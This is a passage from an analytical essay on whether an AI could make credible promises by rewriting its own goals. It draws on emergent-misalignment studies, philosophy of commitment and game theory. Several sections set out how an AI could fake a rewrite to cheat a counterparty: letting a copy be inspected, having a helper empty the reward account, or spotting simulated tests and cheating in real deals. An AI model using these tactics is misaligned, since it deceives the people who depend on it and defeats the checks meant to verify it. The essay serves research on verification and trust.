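If fine-tuning is the practical method, the AI needs to know what else fine-tuning would change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It encouraged users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

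In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on 13 datasets each. They then tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

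Each model's score is the increase in its misbehavior rate divided by the largest increase possible. If the rate was *r* before training and *r′* afterwards, the score is (*r′* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect damage rather than malice. Qwen's low score may come from its unusual design, because the added weights didn't reach the part that passes information between words in 48 of its 64 layers. The control models scored near zero.

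Deception rose in every model and was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. The models already deceived at rates of 46–70% before training, so a modest rise is a large share of the increase still possible. An AI trying to become trustworthy would have particular reason to worry about a rise in deception, and the usual test might not reveal it. The models trained on flawed code gave no misaligned answers, on average, to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, yet scored 0.18 for discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used other language models to judge the answers.

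Researchers disagree about why the effects of the training spread. Nadaf argues that a model treats bad advice as evidence about the kind of character it is playing, and then plays that character everywhere. He compared the model's internal activity when the same text was attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. The difference looked similar across four unrelated subjects, including code, before any harmful training. When he blocked this difference in activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without the harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

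Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the training changes a model's character. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, and found that closer questions drew more harmful answers after training. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models prompted to act as an evil character showed no such pattern. Putting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by 52.5% on average.

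Both accounts imply that much of the spread is predictable before training begins, but they differ over what has to be blocked to stop it. Nadaf could also forecast which questions would shift most from the first step of training.

It is also unclear how robust the effect is. Early experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggested that a few good examples could realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that result came from differences in answer length between the two datasets. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of presenting flawed code as teaching material. In his models, the teaching version produced slightly more misaligned answers than the plain one (4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%).

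### Training in one narrow promise

None of these researchers trained a model to keep a promise, so we can only infer what would happen. Giving Alice a reward is harmless, and the control models that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers hardly changed, which suggests that a decent model would stay decent. But the AI in the promise game would have cheated Alice without the rewrite, so it may not start out decent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had not had the usual safety training and already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Fine-tuning on some harmless human-written datasets up to tripled that rate, and the paper does not establish why.

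The training might also make the AI more generous than it intended. If it is trained to pay Alice when she plays Nice, it could become more willing to pay anyone who asks, or keep paying her after she has released it from the promise. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen mostly in situations resembling the training examples. If those examples were all short messages about payments, the AI might behave quite differently when the promise came up while it was writing software, but Alice needs the promise to hold wherever it comes due.

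Keeping the change narrow may be difficult. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning-rate schedules while training a model on risky financial advice, hoping that one would teach the advice without broader misalignment. None did so to any meaningful degree. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that models learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the training topic. When Nadaf completely blocked the spread of misalignment, the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either.

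If promises work the same way, a penalty for breaking one particular promise could be among the hardest changes to train into a network, even though it is the smallest on paper. General promise-keeping might be easier because it doesn't have to be limited to Alice. I would put little weight on this without a direct test, since harmful advice may spread for reasons that don't apply to promises.

Removing a capability has its own risks. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) links the targeted removal of a model's refusals to broader misalignment. Refusing harmful requests is a safeguard, so removing it is likely riskier than removing an ordinary skill, but an AI that deleted a skill to reassure Alice would still have to check what else had changed.

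### Who can change the weights

An AI that decided to rewrite itself would also need a way to do it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that provides part of this. Given new material, the model writes its own training examples and can specify settings for the update, and fine-tuning then makes a lasting change to its weights. The researchers trained it to write better updates by rewarding it when the updated model did better on a task, and tested it on absorbing new facts and learning from a few examples. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) has a related aim, as its subtitle, "Learning to Self-Modify and Consolidate Memories", indicates.

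SEAL shows that a model can write the material that changes its own weights. But the researchers chose the measure of improvement, and the model learned to produce updates that scored well on it. The model didn't choose between two possible goals for itself, as the AI in the promise game has to, and no one outside had to be persuaded by the change.

AI systems have also become much better at designing training for other models. In *PostTrainBench* (March 2026), agents had to improve small models that hadn't been trained for conversation, working on one test at a time. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions released by the models' makers. In October, *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, working as a team for 104 hours with no research advice from people, had trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base to the level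 of its maker's own release. Their version scored 48.2 on tests the agents didn't know about, and the official version scored 47.9. The effort cost about $12,000. The two studies used different tasks and rules, so their scores don't measure progress directly.

The agents in *Athanor* chose the data and methods, but people set the goal and the tests, and the model the agents trained was not a copy of themselves. The agents checked the format, length and difficulty of their training data but rarely whether its answers were correct. A model can still learn to solve more problems when some of its training answers are wrong, but an AI that trained itself on a few mistaken examples of when to pay Alice might end up with a different promise from the one it made.

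An AI normally can't inspect or change the weights it runs on. For a commercial model, the developer holds the weights. Customers can sometimes fine-tune a version through the developer's service, as Oesterheld and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, but the developer decides what the service allows. Anyone with enough computing power can alter an open-weight model. For now, then, a rewrite usually requires a person to agree to make it. To that person it looks like delegation, because the developer gives the agent different incentives while its own stay the same.

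Alice also has to worry about the AI's owner. As Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, if a commitment works by changing an agent's weights so that it takes some action, its user could shut the agent down. The theories of agent commitment that Tang and colleagues build on distinguish between what an agent can commit itself to and what it can commit others to. A rewrite commits only the AI itself. Suppose the AI has made itself certain to pay, but its owner shares its old scoring and can switch it off once Alice has played Nice. Switching it off gains the owner 2 points and leaves Alice with 0. Her threshold of 1/3 now applies to the owner, so she should play Nice only if she thinks the owner is at least that likely to leave the AI running. A smart contract that already held the reward would pay her whether or not the AI was still running. Chan and colleagues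 expect software of that kind to be more useful in the short term than legal contracts or public announcements, because it is unclear how reliably language models respond to threats of punishment or to social norms.

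## Whether it is rational to make oneself act against one's own goals

Suppose the AI can rewrite itself, Alice can see the change, and nobody will switch the AI off. If the AI has lowered its score for cheating, it acts against its original goal when it later rewards her. If it has only adopted a fixed rule, rewarding her goes against the goal it still holds.

Philosophers have debated the rationality of making oneself act against one's own goals since the 1970s, using examples about nuclear weapons, robbers and stranded motorists. The main parties agree that it can be rational to change oneself in this way. They disagree about whether it is also rational to act on the change afterwards, and some think a good enough reasoner would never need to make it.

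### Parfit's armed robbery

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. If the man opens it, the robber might still kill the whole family, because they could identify his car. If he refuses, the robber might shoot one child to show that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes him extremely irrational for a short time, and he is soon telling the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee, and he has less reason to kill a man who is in no state to note his number plate. Parfit called the case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery" because the man got the idea from Schelling's work on strategy.

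Parfit judges taking the drug separately from what the man does under its influence. Taking it is rational because it gives the family its best chance of survival. If he then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, that is irrational. Parfit calls this combination "rational irrationality". The case counts against the principle that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it is rational to give yourself that motive and would be irrational to lose it. While the robber is in the house, the man has every reason to stay mad, but what he does in that state is still irrational.

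The same thing can happen without drugs. Parfit's character Kate wants above all to write the best books she can, and she works until she is exhausted and depressed. If her interests consist of her own happiness, working this hard is worse for her. But if she cared less about her books, she would find the work boring and be worse off overall. She therefore has good reason to keep a desire that sometimes makes her act against her own interests.

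Parfit does not think such cases refute the theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself. Under that theory, a person's one aim is for his life to go as well as possible, and being rational matters only as far as it serves that aim or forms part of it. Similarly, the AI's goal does not require it to remain an agent that always takes the most points on offer.

### Kavka on intending what one has no reason to do

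The drug works on the man whatever his reasons are, but it is harder to see how he could get the same protection just by making up his mind. Kavka (1978) addresses this question in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people and might endanger humanity.

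Kavka draws three conclusions that sound absurd. It can be right to form an intention to retaliate that it would be wrong to carry out, since forming it will very probably prevent an attack. But a rational and morally good agent can't form that intention, because its intentions follow its reasons for acting, and here it sees conclusive reasons not to act. The good agent may therefore have to corrupt itself deliberately, by becoming someone who gives those reasons far less weight than they deserve.

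An agent can't change its values by willpower alone, so it has to start some process, such as a programme of re-education, that will change them from outside. Kavka compares the agent to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college and hopes to pick up the other students' habits. He also notes that strategists had already discussed handing retaliation over to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. A person's own altered future self could serve the same purpose. An AI that rewrote itself to make a threat credible would be both such a machine and such an altered self.

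One objection is that a good person would probably fail at self-corruption and would do better to bluff. Kavka answers that the agent can try self-corruption and bluff if it fails. Another objection, which he takes from Thomas Nagel, is that justified self-corruption makes no sense, because someone who is justified in giving up their integrity has not given it up. But Kavka distinguishes doing something wrong, which by definition can't be justified, from doing something that will later make one a worse person, which can be.

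Paying Alice isn't wrong, so an AI can bind itself to a promise to pay her without becoming morally worse. But an AI with decent goals would have to become worse to back a cruel threat. The difficulty about forming an intention remains even for a promise, and Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) isolates it in an example with no victims or threats.

A billionaire offers a man a million dollars if the man intends, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check his intention, and the money will be in his bank account hours before he is due to drink. He is free to change his mind and keep the money without drinking. He knows that once the money has arrived, he will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If he plans to change his mind in the morning, he doesn't now intend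 to drink.

He could get round this by giving himself an extra reason to drink. He might arrange that, if he doesn't drink, a contract hands all his money to his least favourite political party or a hitman kills him. The billionaire's terms forbid such arrangements, and also forbid hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention. The million is for intending to drink, so it gives him no reason to actually drink. Kavka concludes that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe.

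This explains why the AI in the promise game can't get 6 simply by resolving to pay. Alice's good opinion gives it a reason to intend to pay her, but not a reason to pay her once she has moved. Rewriting its goals would give the AI that intention, as the hypnotist would in the billionaire's case. The billionaire forbids using a hypnotist, but the AI is free to rewrite its goals in the promise game.

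Philosophers still dispute why the man fails. *Intentions, action, and reasons* (Semerani, 2025) discusses the explanation that the million dollars is a reason to be in a certain state of mind, and that such reasons are not real reasons for an intention. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen approached the puzzle through the link between rationally forming an intention and rationally carrying it out, and *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) criticises both of their answers. McClennen holds more generally that it can be rational to carry through a plan even when a particular step has become disadvantageous. If he is right, an AI that recognises this might keep its promise without rewriting its goals.

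### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier's fullest defence of such conduct is his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that honouring agreements is rational even for people who care only about satisfying their own preferences. He contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps its side of a mutually beneficial agreement when it expects the others to keep theirs, and otherwise does whatever benefits it most.

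*Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) describes how Gauthier compared a disposition to cheat with a disposition to cooperate, assuming that every agent can see every other agent's disposition. One argument favours straightforward maximisation because an agent does better by cheating than by cooperating, whatever the others do. Gauthier rejected it in favour of an argument that allows for the others' behaviour depending on whom they are dealing with. If the others can see that an agent will cheat, they won't make a deal with it, so it never gets the chance to cheat a cooperator.

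Real people can't read each other so reliably. Gauthier calls them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Whether someone does better as a constrained maximiser then depends on how often people make each kind of mistake.

Suppose that agents meet once, in pairs, and that each can cooperate or cheat. Cheating a cooperator is worth 3, mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual cheating is worth 1, and cooperating with a cheat is worth 0. Three probabilities matter:

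- *r* is the share of agents who are constrained maximisers.
- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the probability that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it wrongly cooperates and the other cheats it.

Without cooperation, everyone gets 1. A constrained maximiser gains a point when it cooperates with another constrained maximiser and loses a point when a straightforward maximiser cheats it, so it expects 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 points when it cheats a constrained one, so it expects 1 + 2*rq*. The constrained maximiser does better when *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, or equivalently when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*.

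For example, if half the agents are constrained maximisers, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, then the ratio *p*/*q* is 6, above the threshold of 3. Constrained maximisers average 1.25 points and straightforward ones 1.10. If *q* rises to 0.2, the ratio falls to the threshold and both average 1.20. If *q* stays at 0.1 but only a tenth of agents are constrained maximisers, the threshold rises to 11, and constrained maximisers average 0.97 points while straightforward ones average 1.02. The first few agents to become trustworthy may therefore do worse, because they rarely meet others who will cooperate with them.

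The AI's decision is easier in the promise game, because Alice moves first and can't cheat it. If she plays Nice with probability *p* when the AI will pay and *q* when it won't, being trustworthy is worth 2 + 4*p* to the AI and being a cheat is worth 2 + 6*q*. It should make itself trustworthy if *p* is more than 1.5 times *q*. The number of other trustworthy AIs matters only if it affects Alice's beliefs.

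So far, Gauthier has argued only that an agent benefits from having the disposition. Parfit would agree that an agent can benefit from it, and should acquire it in those cases. Gauthier also claims that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. On his view, the AI would be acting rationally when it gave up 2 points to pay Alice, even though it gained nothing from it.

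### The coconut and the bomb

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replies that a disposition can be worth having even though it is irrational to act on it. In his main example, two people are on a desert island. One owns a bomb and has made the other his slave by being disposed to carry out his threats. She can free herself by becoming disposed to ignore threats, since the bomber can see that she has changed and should then stop making them. She makes the change, but in a lapse of attention he threatens to blow them both up unless she hands him a coconut. She is now disposed to refuse, which will kill her.

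Gauthier once accepted that she would be rational to refuse. He later modified his view, and Parfit considers three versions of it. The table shows what each version implies about the coconut case and about a promise that someone could break unnoticed.

| Acting on a disposition is rational if the agent | Refusing the coconut | Keeping a promise it could secretly break |
|---|---|---|
| Had good reason to expect a benefit when acquiring it | Rational | Rational |
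| Still has reason to think that acquiring it made life better overall | Rational if the disposition saved her life earlier | Rational if earlier benefits outweigh the cost |
| Has reason to think that having it now makes life better | Irrational | Irrational |

The version in the bottom row avoids the absurd result about the coconut but gives up the conclusion that Gauthier wanted. In the promise game, once Alice has played Nice, being trustworthy brings the AI no further benefit and loses it 2 points. The version in the middle row still supports paying, because the AI's trustworthiness has brought it 6 points instead of 2. But it implies that someone should die rather than hand over a coconut because of a benefit she received years ago, even though, in Parfit's example, rescuers have just landed and she would soon be free.

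The robbery creates a similar difficulty. Gauthier said that the drugged man's crazy acts were rational because they helped convince the robber that threats were useless. Parfit changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The crazy acts now achieve nothing, but they still come from an advantageous disposition, so Gauthier has to count them as rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

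Gauthier also defended his view by arguing that people would do better if they believed it. He originally started from the standard theory, on which people should do whatever serves their interests. Believing his view would serve their interests, so under the standard theory they should adopt it. Shelly Kagan pointed out the flaw in this argument. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's view must be false, because the two contradict each other. If the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe don't support anything. A useful belief can also be plainly false. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie.

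Gauthier made a better argument in his work on nuclear deterrence. He claimed that if it is rational to adopt a policy, the actions it requires can't be irrational. The philosopher David Lewis disagreed, because he thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate and still irrational to do it. Parfit supports Lewis by arguing that the policy succeeds because of the intention or disposition, and that the acts are only unwelcome side effects of having it. In the promise game, the AI gets its 4 extra points because Alice expects it to pay, and it has already secured Nice by the time it does.

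Parfit seems to have the stronger argument about what "rational" means. Gauthier can reply that nobody can reliably have the disposition without performing the acts, but that shows only that the acts are a drawback one must accept to have the disposition. By 1994 Gauthier had stopped defending the rationality of carrying out a costly threat, though he still defended keeping a costly assurance, and by 2013 he had stopped describing his agents as constrained maximisers.

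Before Alice moves, the two philosophers both advise the AI to make itself trustworthy if she is likely enough to notice. They disagree about how it should later regard its payment. If the AI still scores cheating at 8 and accepts Parfit's view, it will see paying as a mistake that it is disposed to make, and would gladly lose the disposition. If it has changed that score to 5, paying is the better option by its own scoring, and the puzzle about irrational acts doesn't arise. Alice therefore has a reason to prefer a changed goal to a fixed rule that the AI might reconsider.

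### The reasoner who needs no rewrite

Parfit's other famous example in *Reasons and Persons* has become a standard test for theories of rational choice. A man's car breaks down in the desert, and only one other driver is near. He promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He cannot lie convincingly. He also never does anything that he believes will be worse for himself, so he knows that he won't pay once he is home. The driver can tell, so she leaves him in the desert.

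Parfit argues that the man could not save himself by deciding to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. He concludes that someone like this would benefit from becoming trustworthy. Many writers on the online forum LessWrong conclude instead that the man is using the wrong decision theory. A decision theory specifies how an agent should choose among its options, given its goals and beliefs.

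Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that will cause the best results. Once the hitchhiker is home, paying causes nothing except the loss of his money, so he doesn't pay. Under functional decision theory, he should choose as though he were setting the output of his decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in the driver's judgement of him. If he is someone who pays, she will see it and rescue him, so he pays. Under updateless decision theory he also pays, because an agent should follow the policy that would have seemed best beforehand, even after it learns facts that make a step in that policy bad for it.

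An AI that used either of these theories would not need to rewrite its goals to benefit from Alice's ability to read it. It would still score cheating at 8, but it would compare a policy of paying, which brings 6, with a policy of cheating, which brings 2 because Alice would foresee the cheating. Such an AI would also resist some threats. Suppose a blackmailer can predict the AI very well and will threaten it only if he expects it to give in, because making a threat has some downside for him. If the AI's policy is never to pay him, he is very unlikely to threaten it.

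Bomb, an example devised by the philosopher Will MacAskill, shows a drawback of this approach. An agent must take one of two boxes, and it can see a live bomb in the left one. The right box is safe but costs a little to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only if it expected the agent to choose the right box, and its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box and burn to death. Judged in advance, that policy almost always saves the small cost and almost never kills the agent. Many academic philosophers think the advice to take the left box discredits the theory.

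The woman on the island faces much the same problem. Her policy was excellent, but the act it now requires is fatal. The newer theories have therefore moved the dispute between Parfit and Gauthier without settling it. Some defenders of these theories respond that the agent should think of itself as having made one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to bind itself to do. Parfit could accept that this commitment is worth making and still call the fatal choice irrational. For an AI that does not already reason this way, making the commitment amounts to rewriting its decision rule.

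Even an AI that has always reasoned this way gains nothing from it unless others can tell that it does, just as the stranded man is rescued only because the driver can tell he will keep his promise.

Functional decision theory does not by itself make an AI honest. If Alice trusts every AI because half of them are honest and she can't tell which, this AI's own policy doesn't affect her choice. Under the theory, it should then cheat, unless enough other AIs reason the same way for their shared policy to affect whom she trusts. When Alice can sometimes read the AI, it should pay only if she is more than one and a half times as likely to play Nice with an AI that pays as with one that doesn't. The AI faced the same threshold when deciding whether to become a constrained maximiser. An AI that had really lowered its score for cheating would pay Alice even if she trusted everyone blindly, so a rewritten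 goal could protect her more than a good decision theory.

A causal decision theorist can also make itself trustworthy by rewriting itself before Alice inspects it, but it has no reason to make itself keep promises to someone whose decision the rewrite can't affect. Suppose Alice studied a copy of the AI last month, predicted from it how the AI would behave, and has already fixed her move. Rewriting itself today can't change that prediction. According to causal decision theory, the best rewrite would make the AI keep promises to people who judge it from now on, but not to those who judged it earlier, including Alice. An AI that had used functional decision theory all along would keep its promises to Alice too, because the copy she studied made its decisions in the same way.

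## Whether the other party can verify the rewrite

A rewrite helps the AI only if Alice believes it happened, and the AI would do even better if she believed in a rewrite that never happened. In the promise game, an AI that really lowers the score it assigns to cheating gets 6. An AI that persuades her it has done so, and then withholds the reward, gets 8. The calculation is the same as for an AI deciding whether to become trustworthy, so faking gives the higher expected score if Alice is more than two-thirds as likely to trust a fake rewrite as a real one.

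Alice can work this out too, so she will discount every claim, including the true ones. An AI that has honestly rewritten itself needs her to be able to tell the difference. She has three things to find out:

1. Does the system she is examining have the promised disposition?
2. Will that same system decide whether she gets the reward?
3. Has the AI arranged anything beforehand that would defeat the promise, such as a copy, a helper or a change in its surroundings?

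Even if Alice can examine an AI's rewritten goals, the AI could still cheat her. It might rewrite a copy of itself, let her examine the copy, and leave the decision about the reward to the original. Or it might actually rewrite itself, but first tell another program to empty the account that holds the reward. The rewritten AI would want to pay Alice but have nothing to pay her with, and the trick would be worth 8 by its old scoring. Examining its goals could not expose this second trick, because they would be exactly as promised.

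The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the same worry about agents that redesign themselves to be easy to read. It would take a lot of resources to check that such an agent had not secretly changed something outside itself before the redesign. A rule that agents must disclose everything relevant would be impossibly strict, since even tiny differences in what two agents know can matter.

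If Alice is 70% sure of each of the three points, and her doubts are independent, she is only 34% sure that the AI will pay, barely above her threshold of 1/3. If her payoff from being cheated were −5, she would need to be about 91% sure of each point.

### How good a test has to be

Suppose a share *h* of the AIs that claim to have rewritten themselves have really done so, and a test passes all of these and a share *f* of the fakes. An AI that passes is then genuine with probability *h*/(*h* + (1 − *h*)*f*). If one claimant in ten is genuine, Alice should trust an AI that passes only if the test passes no more than about 22% of fakes. The table gives this limit for other cases.

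| Share of claimants that are genuine | Limit if being cheated leaves Alice at 0 | Limit if it leaves her at −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No limit | 33% |
| 10% | 22% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.34% |

When half of the claimed rewrites are genuine, Alice doesn't need a test in the original game, because she would play Nice with any claimant. When genuine rewrites are rare or the stakes are high, she needs a test that catches almost every fake. If the test also failed half of the genuine AIs, it would have to let through 11% of the fakes instead of 22%, because the test affects her confidence only through the ratio between the two pass rates.

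Two weak tests can replace a strong one if they fail independently. If one claimant in ten is genuine and each test passes 40% of fakes, neither test is good enough alone, but only 16% of fakes would pass both. If a single trick gets a fake through both tests, 40% of fakes still pass.

The share of genuine claimants also depends on the test. If Alice trusts every AI that passes, and the test lets through fewer than two-thirds of fakes, each AI has a reason to actually rewrite itself, so the share should rise towards 100%. But this undermines the test, because once Alice is certain that every claimant is genuine, she will treat any failure as the test's mistake and play Nice anyway. An AI that fakes a rewrite will then get a payoff of 8.

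### Commitment under imperfect observation

Economists encountered this problem in models of firms, where a company can gain by committing to a plan before its rival chooses. These models usually assume that one side moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, relaxed the second assumption and found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the advantage of moving first.

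Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose S or C. If they choose at the same moment, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, so the follower also chooses C and each gets 4. If the leader could visibly commit to S, the follower would answer with S and the leader would get 5. But if the follower sees the leader's choice correctly only 99% of the time, no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone) has the leader choosing S for certain. A follower who was sure the leader had chosen S would play S even when the signal showed C, because she would assume the signal was wrong. The leader could then switch to C without changing her response and get 6.

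Bagwell's claim concerns pure strategies, where players do not randomise. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) found in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that if players may randomise, the same game always has an equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small. Turocy's program finds three equilibria at 99% accuracy. In the first, both players choose C. In the second, the leader rarely chooses S, and in the third, the leader nearly always chooses S. The third exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

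The promise game has a similar equilibrium. Suppose Alice's test gives the wrong result 1% of the time, for real rewrites and fakes alike. The AI rewrites itself with probability 0.98. Alice plays Nice whenever the AI passes, and also 66% of the time when it fails. A real rewrite and a fake are then both worth about 5.99 to the AI, so it has no reason to change its probability of rewriting. Alice is willing to play Nice after a failure because fakes are so rare that a third of failures are false alarms, which is exactly the chance at which she is indifferent between playing Nice and not. This equilibrium holds until the test's error rate reaches 40%.

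Another equilibrium always exists, in which Alice plays Mean whatever the test shows and the AI doesn't rewrite itself because it sees no benefit. A good test therefore makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria, which selects the one near full commitment.

People seem to pick it too. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), Huck and Müller had 120 economics students play a game with the same structure as Bagwell's, with a new partner in each of five rounds. In one version, the second player saw the first player's choice directly. In the other two, the first player hid the choice inside an envelope, and the experimenters wrote either that choice or the opposite one on the outside, depending on a numbered chip drawn from an urn. The writing on the envelope had a 1% chance of being wrong in one of these versions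 and a 10% chance in the other.

With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 first players committed themselves in the opening round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. A further group of 11 pairs played ten rounds with 10% noise, and the number rose from 3 in the first round to 9 in each of the last three. When the writing on the envelope indicated a commitment, the second players ignored it in only 16 of 212 cases. First players learned this and committed themselves more often. Commitment was less common in the last round when the second player saw everything, which Huck and Müller attributed partly to boredom.

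Errors are a bigger problem in the promise game than in this experiment, where chips determined them. Nobody could influence the chips, and the errors were as likely to hurt the first player as to help. An AI that fakes a rewrite will try to cause errors in its own favour, so Alice can't treat the test's error rate as fixed. If many AIs study the test, the rate measured last year may be a poor guide to the next AI she meets.

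*The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, if observing the leader's move also has a small cost, both players end up with the payoffs they would get if the move were invisible. The logic resembles Bagwell's, since a follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to look. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational.

The promise game offers a way round this, because the AI has only two options and Alice can check at random. Suppose a perfect check takes 0.1 points off her payoff. In equilibrium, she checks one claimant in three and trusts the rest. An AI that fakes the rewrite then gets 8 points two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, which averages 6, the same as for a real rewrite. A tenth of the AIs are fakes, because at that share Alice's expected gain from a check equals the 0.1 points she loses by making it. She would do better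 by checking half of them, since every AI would then prefer to rewrite itself. But if they all did, she would rather skip the checks, and the AIs would expect her to. To keep checking half, she needs a commitment device of her own, such as an outside inspector with a fixed quota.

When several parties make and observe commitments, small errors in observation can also matter more. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that outcomes in which nobody randomises may disappear with even a tiny amount of noise. For almost all payoffs, though, at least one outcome of the noiseless game still has a close counterpart when the noise is small.

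Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, modeled populations of agents that meet at random to play a game. Each agent acts on its own preferences, but the game's real payoffs determine which agents multiply. If agents can always see each other's preferences, any outcome that lasts must be efficient, meaning roughly that no other way of playing would give them more on average. If they never see them, a lasting outcome must be an equilibrium of the real payoffs, so caring about something else, such as keeping one's word, can't sustain a better outcome.

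For outcomes in which agents don't randomise, both conclusions also hold when agents almost always or almost never see each other's preferences. However, even a tiny chance of seeing them can unsettle a poor outcome that would last if preferences were never visible. The model doesn't include deliberate rewriting, but it would describe a market in which developers copy whichever agents earn the most.

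### Testing the rewritten network

A neural network has no readable entry for its goal, so the obvious way to check the goal is to watch what the network does. A commenter on the forum post suggested how two networks of roughly human ability might do this. They couldn't find an intention to betray by looking at each other's weights, but they could exchange copies of themselves and run the copies in invented situations, including ones where betrayal would benefit the copy. Alice could test the AI the same way, by playing Nice in a thousand simulated deals and counting the rewards.

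A fake will try to tell simulated deals from real ones. Suppose it recognises each test with probability *d*, pays when it does, and cheats otherwise. If its mistakes are independent, it passes all *n* tests with probability *d*^*n*. If *d* is 0.9, 15 tests bring the pass rate for fakes below the 22% that Alice needs when one claimant in ten is genuine. If *d* is 0.99, she needs 150 tests, and if the fake always recognises a test, no number is enough. Making the tests more realistic therefore helps her more than running more of them.

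The simulations also have to involve something worth cheating for. The forum post points out that if the stakes in a relationship grow over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. Keeping a series of small promises is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep a large one. A commenter replied that this problem partly corrects itself. If observers gave low-stakes honesty little weight, agents who were only pretending would stop bothering with it, which would make it better evidence again, until the two effects balanced.

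Ordinary tests can also miss important differences, as they did with the models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned. Alice therefore needs to test the behaviour she cares about, in the situations where the AI will have to keep its promise, rather than rely on a general test of good character.

Looking inside the network could in principle catch a fake that behaves perfectly under test. The forum post describes two broad approaches. One tries to explain a finished model, for instance by working out which features of its training data shaped it, and the other builds models that people can understand from the start, for instance because they have few active parts or use separate modules for separate tasks. Some researchers argue that the second approach sacrifices less performance than it seems to, because many prediction tasks have a large number of different models that do about equally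 well, and some of those are probably simple enough to read.

According to the post, this probably doesn't hold for a general intelligence, especially a competitive one that has to be efficient, and modules probably wouldn't help much. Alice might read the module that handles payments and find no flaws, while the rest of the AI feeds it a false report that she played Mean. Even if she can explain why the AI did something in the past, she may not be able to predict what it will do in a particular deal. For a single promise, though, she only needs to know which parts of the mind can affect the payment, which is easier if the AI's designers kept those parts few.

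### Watching the rewrite happen

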